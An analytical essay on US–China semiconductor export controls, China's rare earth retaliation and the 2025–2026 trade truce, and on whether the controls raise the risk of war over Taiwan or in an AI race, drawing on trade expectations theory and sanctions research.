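China's most effective measure, its restriction of rare earth exports, began as a response to tariffs. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and two days later China required licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers need these magnets for motors, and weapons makers need them for missiles and aircraft. The United States got 70 percent of its rare earth imports from China, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. Within weeks, Ford had to stop production at a plant.

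Chip controls soon became part of the same dispute. In May, Washington warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips could break US export rules, and Beijing responded by slowing rare earth licensing, according to Kelly and Hirson in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*. Washington then cut off supplies of ethane, aircraft parts and chip-design software. Both governments backed down over the summer.

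The affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 30 September 2025, started the next round of the dispute. Before then, a company on the Entity List could often buy through a subsidiary. The rule covered any company at least 50 percent owned by listed owners, and BIS added their stakes together, so it applied to a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. BIS later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean only 245 fewer license applications. That number may understate the rule's reach, since many exporters would have stopped selling rather than apply.

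On the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. Nexperia's owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the rule covered Nexperia too. Dutch officials said they feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and money out of Europe. On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Those operations packaged most of Nexperia's chips, so carmakers soon ran short, and Honda cut production in North America. China was responding to the Dutch government, although the American rule had made the dispute more serious. China began to exempt civilian orders in November, and the Dutch government then suspended the order that had given it control over Nexperia's decisions.

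China responded to Washington on 9 October, when MOFCOM added five rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign goods, much as the United States does with the foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. MOFCOM would also review case by case any application to use rare earths in making advanced chips. The rules on foreign goods would start in December. Evan Medeiros, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, told the Trivium China Podcast that this phased start gave both sides time to step back.

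The next day, Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent. But on 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend the newest measures. BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. China suspended its October rules for a year, along with the clause of the December 2024 notice that banned mineral exports to the United States. It kept the rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025 and the ban on supplying American military users.

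### The truce and the Shenzhen summit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had suspended the affiliates rule only until 10 November 2026, when it would have taken effect again automatically. Trump and Xi extended the truce in Washington that September, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. On the day BIS published the extension, MOFCOM said it would keep restrictions on 16 American companies and other bodies suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

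Both governments were still adding restrictions in the summer of 2026. The US telecom regulator took several actions against Chinese companies that summer, and China retaliated with four measures on 5 August. China's cabinet had also issued three decrees within 90 days that expanded its powers to punish foreign companies. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) put the American rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its control lists. Medeiros said this made export controls look increasingly like industrial policy.

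BIS then filed its remote-access rule on 16 November. The next day, MOFCOM said it would take countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Guo, the foreign ministry spokesperson, said the rule went against understandings between the two governments, Xinhua reported.

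The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They spoke warmly for about an hour. Trump praised the Board of Trade that the two governments had set up after a summit in May, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The board had first met six days earlier, by video. Beijing's account of the summit mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said Beijing had learned not to deliver its whole side of a bargain at once.

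Five days after the summit, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). That is 17 days after the truce expires. MOFCOM again kept the ban on supplying American military users in force. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December, where they may extend the truce again.

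### Spiral, deterrence or long-term plan?

In a spiral, each side's reply provokes a stronger one from the other. China's measures did become harsher, moving from licenses for all buyers to a ban on one country and then to control over foreign goods. But until 2025, most of the provocation came from the US side. BIS justified its 2023 and 2024 rules by citing loopholes and China's progress in chipmaking, not Chinese mineral controls. Both sides escalated in the spring and autumn of 2025, but pulled back after talks each time. The remote-access rule also fits a spiral poorly, because domestic politics, including the reaction to allegations of chip diversion, influenced it more than any Chinese measure did.

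Beijing may instead have planned some of these measures for its own reasons. It passed an export control law in 2020 and issued detailed regulations on dual-use goods two months before the ban of December 2024, as Thomson Reuters' *China* (2024) notes. The antimony licenses had no obvious trigger. Officials could hardly have designed the graphite licenses in three days or the mineral ban in one. They more likely prepared the tools in advance and used them when Washington gave them an occasion. If Beijing had wanted the mineral ban purely for its own security, though, it would have had little reason to suspend it in a trade deal. The ban on military users, which China has never suspended, looks much more like a lasting security policy.

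Since Busan, each government has had reason to fear the other's next move. Kelly and Hirson call this "mutually assured supply chain disruption," after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. There is good evidence that it restrained Washington for a time. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration declined to impose new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. China threatened countermeasures on 17 November 2026 and extended a concession a week later.

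Medeiros doubts that mutual deterrence explains the calm, because losing a supply of magnets does not threaten a country's existence and a government may decide to accept the damage. He gives more weight to Trump's wish for good relations with Xi and expects open rivalry to return once the summits end. The remote-access rule supports part of this argument, because fear of retaliation did not stop Washington from issuing it. But the administration did not end its suspension of the affiliates rule, which had led to China's broadest mineral controls. Chinese retaliation therefore escalated the dispute in 2025, but it also made Washington more careful about some of its controls.

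That leverage may not last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised in 2025 to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, and China has been trying for longer to end its dependence on foreign chips.

### The Mate 60 and DeepSeek

On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometer process, which US officials had hoped to keep out of China's reach. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older deep ultraviolet ones. These can print such fine features by exposing a layer several times, but this takes longer and tends to ruin more chips. The phone showed that SMIC could make the chip, but not whether it could do so cheaply or in the numbers that AI data centers require. The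 phone went on sale before the Dutch licensing rule for deep ultraviolet machines took effect that September.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, raised a different doubt about the controls in January 2025 with R1, which came close to the best American systems on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, had cost less than $6 million in computing time. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Yet *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that both models relied on Nvidia's H800 chip. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success reflects the gap in the first rule as much as Chinese engineers' ability to cope without American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem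 was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers copied public language-model software projects to build on. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per China-linked project and by 0.012 per American project. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that need less computing power. The timing fits the idea that the controls pushed developers toward open models, which they can run and modify themselves. But China was promoting open-source software before the controls, and the study shows an association without establishing that the controls caused these changes.

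### Do the controls still bind?

Chinese chipmakers continue to expand. SMIC's monthly capacity rose from the equivalent of 1.02 million eight-inch wafers in September 2025 to about 1.12 million in September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). This total includes every kind of chip SMIC makes, so it is a poor measure of the supply of AI processors. Huawei's Ascend chips can run DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro model, but running a model is easier than training one.

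Tao's article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with good reason to play down the effects of the controls, so its admissions carry more weight. A Chinese industry expert told the paper that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck and that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time." Nvidia's shipments of H200-class chips had also stopped, forcing companies that had planned to use the H200 to change course.

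Nvidia argues that the controls strengthen its competitors. In May 2025, Huang called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent in four years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, asked the Biden administration in 2023 to hold off on further restrictions. These companies have a financial interest in the argument because the controls reduce their sales, but it is plausible. One analyst told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. The controls can give Huawei more customers while limiting how many chips its suppliers can make.

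Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first matters as much as US policy assumes. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gained power by spreading technologies such as electricity through the whole economy, not by inventing them or dominating a new industry. Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained far more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use. If AI works the same way, a lead of a few months in developing the most advanced systems will matter less than how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI well. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026.

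Ding's argument is weaker against the military case for the controls, because an army may benefit from even a short lead in a particular capability. Adoption also takes computing power, since every query to a model runs on chips. But chips from Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon can already handle many of those queries, so the controls probably slow the spread of AI in China less than they slow the training of its most advanced models.

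## Do the controls make a US–China war more likely?

China has so far answered the chip controls with economic measures, such as its restrictions on mineral exports. Washington and Moscow restricted trade with each other for decades without going to war, so retaliation and bad relations do not show that a war is coming. The argument that the controls could lead to war depends on what Chinese leaders expect to happen to their country's trade.

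### Trade expectations theory

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether trade keeps the peace. Liberals argue that it does, because both countries would lose their trade in a war. Realists, who emphasize states' competition for power and security, argue that trade leaves a country dependent on suppliers who may cut it off, and that its leaders may fight to secure what they need. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) that either side can be right. Under his trade expectations theory, a dependent state stays peaceful while its leaders expect trade to continue, and grows more willing to fight when they expect to lose it.

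An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can flip. Suppose that continued trade is worth 100 to a dependent state and that losing it would cost 60. War is worth −10, after its leaders weigh what they might win against what they would lose. If they think trade is 90 percent likely to continue, peace is worth far more than war:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84

If they think it is only 30 percent likely to continue, war looks slightly better:

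0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12

Peace and war are equally attractive when 100p − 60(1 − p) = −10, where p is the probability that trade continues. That gives p = 50/160, or about 31 percent. The two cases have the same amount of trade today and differ only in the forecast.

By the same arithmetic, a trade cutoff would not lead to war if leaders valued war at −200, perhaps because it could turn nuclear. Peace would be worth −60 to them even if they were certain of losing their trade, so they would choose peace whatever they expected to happen to trade.

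Copeland applied the theory to chips in August 2022, about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted them. He wrote that China depended on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. He argued that if Beijing suspected Washington would cut off that supply, it might take the island at once rather than accept long-term decline. He noted that a prominent Chinese economist had called that June for an invasion to secure Taiwan's chip plants if the United States ever imposed sanctions like those on Russia. One economist's remark is weak evidence of what China's leaders think. Copeland advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwan's chips, even if it were denied the machines to make them. The October rule restricted China's access to both advanced chips and the machines to make them.

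Three years later, in an interview for Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland said the restrictions had slowed China and should continue. He thought an attack on Taiwan very unlikely. By his figures, exports and imports equal 38 percent of China's economy, and he believes its leaders know how much a war would damage that trade. He also gave weight to Biden's assurance in 2023 that Washington was "de-risking" rather than decoupling. If he is right, Beijing can tolerate limits on chips as long as it expects the rest of its trade to continue.

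### The oil embargo of 1941

Copeland told Bloomberg that trade was directly related to at least 75 percent of the big conflicts between great powers over the past 250 years. That count is his own, and trade can be related to a war without being its main cause. The case he most often cites as a warning about China is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials used the freeze to stop the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined in. Japan had roughly two years of oil in reserve, and less if it went to war, so its navy grew weaker with every month of delay. Copeland estimates that Japan was declining by about 20 percent a year. He concludes from Japanese documents that in April its leaders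 still had mixed expectations about trade, that they then offered major concessions, and that by November they were certain diplomacy would not bring the oil back. In December Japan attacked the American fleet and invaded Southeast Asia, where the Dutch East Indies had the oil it needed.

The embargo explains the timing of Japan's attack better than it explains the conflict with the United States. Japan had been trying to conquer China since 1937, and Roosevelt acted because that war was spreading. Washington also made Japan's withdrawal from China a condition for restoring trade, and Tokyo refused.

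The chip controls differ from the oil embargo in several ways that matter to the theory:

| | Oil in 1941 | Advanced chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | The navy and much of industry would stop when reserves ran out | AI developers fall behind over years, while most of the economy keeps running |
| Substitutes | Synthetic oil, which Japan failed to make in quantity | Huawei's chips, or larger numbers of weaker foreign ones |
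| Stocks | Oil is gone once a ship burns it | A chip works for years, although newer ones overtake it |
| Nuclear weapons | Neither country had them | Both countries have them |

Every difference in the table makes war less attractive to China than it was to Japan. Nuclear weapons matter most, because they make war worse than almost any loss of trade.

The Cold War is a closer comparison, since the United States then kept technology from a rival with nuclear weapons. Modern Diplomacy's *International Conflicts from the View of Trade Expectations Theory*, by a researcher at a Chinese think tank, summarizes Copeland's account of this period. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower was unwilling to relax restrictions on trade with the Soviet Union. Copeland argues that this alienated Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and contributed to the extreme tensions of 1960–1962, the years of the Berlin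 Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. Those crises had more immediate causes, and the two countries traded little. But if Copeland is even partly right, trade restrictions can contribute to a nuclear crisis even when no war follows.

### Research on sanctions and armed disputes

Other political scientists have looked for a pattern across many cases. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) tested whether sanctions replace military force or lead to it. They found that the use of force became more likely after a country imposed sanctions. The increase was statistically significant, which means it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a significant increase can still be small.

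Lektzian and Sprecher argue that a government shows it is serious when it accepts harm to itself in order to punish another. Democratic leaders face pressure at home to design sanctions that do little harm to their own side, so the target may doubt their resolve. Yet the same leaders lose face with voters if they back down. Lektzian and Sprecher use this to explain why democracies were highly likely to end up in a militarized dispute after using sanctions. Such disputes include threats and shows of force, and few become wars.

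Peterson and Drury (2011) studied pairs of countries from 1914 to 2000 and found that sanctioned countries were also more likely to face military action from states that were not sanctioning them. They suggest that sanctions make violence against the target more acceptable to others. It is hard to imagine this happening to China, since few countries would dare to attack it.

All such findings are hard to interpret because governments tend to sanction countries they are already quarrelling with, so the quarrel may cause both the sanctions and the fighting. When the threat of sanctions alone works, no sanctions follow and the success is easy to miss. Di Lonardo and Tyson's *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions* calls the challenge posed by these selection problems "insurmountable."

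*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) is more hopeful, concluding that sanctions can be an alternative to war. It uses a game-theory model and two historical cases rather than statistics, so it has no effect size to compare with the other studies. In the model, one country is gaining power, and its rival fears what it will demand once it is stronger. Because the rival cannot rely on a promise of restraint, it may prefer to attack while it still has the advantage. Sanctions give it another option because they slow the shift in power.

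Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* describes how Iran, which depended on Western weapons, lost access to spare parts during its war with Iraq in the 1980s and ended the war with 12 working helicopters out of an original 500. In the model the article discusses, very weak sanctions fail to change the balance of power, while very harsh ones can push the target to arm faster or to attack before the sanctions take effect.

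In this model, the US–China war that sanctions would prevent is an American attack on a rising China. Hardly anyone in Washington proposes such an attack, so the controls can do little to reduce that danger. The warning about harsh sanctions is more relevant, because it describes what Copeland feared Beijing might do.

The statistical research on sanctions fits the chip controls poorly. Unlike most sanctions, the controls came with no demand, so Washington never had to decide whether to respond to a refusal with force. They have also cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, while Lektzian and Sprecher have in mind sanctions that cost the sender little. Most targets of sanctions are far weaker than China, and there have been too few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals to study statistically.

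### Taiwan and the silicon shield

Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, is the most likely place for a US–China war to start. Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry protects them. This "silicon shield" supposedly works because both China and the United States would lose the industry's output in a war.

Because the controls stop China from buying TSMC's best AI processors, China has less to lose if a war destroys the factories that make them, while American companies such as Nvidia would lose as much as ever. But *Tech War 2.0* (Teer 2025) points out that China can still buy the simpler chips that most of its industry uses. A war would also endanger nearly all of China's foreign trade. Copeland cites an estimate that full decoupling and sanctions could shrink China's economy by 15 to 17 percent, a far greater loss than that of AI processors alone.

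China could not end its shortage by capturing Taiwan's chip factories. Japan could pump oil from the wells it seized, but a chip fab depends on its suppliers every day. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser until 2021, writes in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter for the Hoover Institution, that even an undamaged fab would struggle without its Taiwanese staff and the parts, materials and software that American, Japanese and other foreign companies provide. Some nationalist commentators in China assume the opposite, so this dependence protects Taiwan only if China's leaders are better informed. Beijing might also attack to deny the chips to the United States, which would not require working factories.

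The controls may also deter an attack by keeping China's armed forces weaker than they would otherwise be. Teer presents this as a large part of the controls' purpose, since China already has the advantages of proximity, scale and industrial capacity around Taiwan. But most weapons use older chips, so the effect depends on military uses of AI and will take years to build up. Chinese commanders who expect to fall further behind have a reason to act sooner, though they may find it hard to tell whether they will. In a master's thesis, *Semiconductors and the Calculation of the Balance of Power*, Weinstein (2023) argues that the chip industry changes too unpredictably for anyone to predict shifts in military power with confidence. That raises the risk of miscalculation, but it also makes it harder for a government to be sure that it must fight now or lose its chance.

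Pottinger makes a broader case that controls deter. He calls an attack on Taiwan "an act of optimism" on Xi's part, because Xi would have to believe that war would achieve more than peace and that China could manage the costs. Dependence on foreign chips and tools gives Xi less reason to believe the second. Pottinger therefore wants the United States and its allies to prolong that dependence and to extend the controls to tools for making older, 28-nanometer chips. He compares his aim to stopping China from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, rather than cutting off its oil. However, he thinks Beijing does not yet fear a silicon shield and that chips are "unlikely to be a primary factor" in its decision about whether to go to war.

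This is close to Copeland's advice of 2022, although Copeland was more worried about provoking Beijing. Both would let China buy most foreign chips but deny it the most advanced chipmaking machines. China would then risk losing its supply of foreign chips if it went to war. The October 2022 rule suited this plan less well than the H200 sales that Trump later approved, because the rule pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers. Once those suppliers are good enough, China will no longer have the dependence on foreign chips that is supposed to deter it.

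The risk of war also depends on how harshly Washington applies the controls. In *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, a conversation published by Schneider and held soon after the 2022 rule, Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said that escalation over technology and escalation over Taiwan could intersect, and that a blunt approach might push China toward "an existential crisis." She added that American partners worried about this and that Japan knew from its own history what a cornered country might do.

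### The record since 2022

China and the United States have not fought in the four years since the October 2022 rule. China's large military exercises around Taiwan have followed political events, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, a meeting between Taiwan's president and Pelosi's successor in April 2023, and the inauguration of a new Taiwanese president in May 2024. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This record is fairly good evidence that new chip rules do not set off military action by themselves.

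Four years without a war are weak evidence about whether the controls raised the risk of one, because wars between great powers are so rare. If the controls had tripled the annual risk from 1 percent to 3 percent (these numbers are invented), the chance of four years without a war would have fallen only from 96 percent to 89 percent.

The record also does not show what Beijing would have done without the controls, or how it would respond to a complete cutoff, which Washington has never tried. Copeland could use Japanese government documents to trace how expectations changed in 1941, but outsiders have no similar records of what Xi and his advisers said to one another in 2022.

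### The AI race

The stakes would be higher if AI could decide the balance of power. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, has argued for the controls on that basis. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy.

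In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, which China could not get if Washington enforced the controls well. He feared that if both countries had such AI, China might devote more talent and money to its military uses and pull ahead. If only the United States and its allies had it, their lead might last, because AI can help build better AI. This implies that controls could prevent a war by leaving China too far behind to expect to win one. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the policy.

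Paul Triolo, a consultant who specializes in Chinese technology policy, called the American approach "a costly illusion of control" in the title of a 2025 essay. He argues that the United States is not guaranteed to win a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), that China does not appear to be racing toward it, and that a race would make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. Some Chinese companies do want to build superintelligence, including Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as a goal in September 2025. But these companies' goals don't show that the Chinese government has a program to build it, and Beijing may be more likely to start one if it believes that Washington is racing to dominate China.

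Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that a country that races may lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. The temptation would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments could also misjudge each other, since they cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. They might fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers they rely on for nuclear retaliation.

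Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive attack would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's program. It is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Still, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again.

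In the earlier example, war had a value of −200, and no loss of trade was bad enough to make fighting worthwhile. But if Chinese leaders came to value losing access to chips at −300, because they believed they would then lose the AI race, they would prefer war whenever they put the chance of keeping that access below 25 percent. The danger of denying China chips therefore depends on how decisive its leaders think AI will be. Americans who justify the controls by saying that AI will decide who dominates the world may be encouraging Chinese leaders to believe it too.

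A race could also lead developers to take less care with safety. They would have less time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and a developer that skipped this work might finish first. Supporters of the controls reply that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right.

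Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan works only if China does not attack before the United States reaches superintelligence and Washington uses its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. American companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China does not reduce that pressure.
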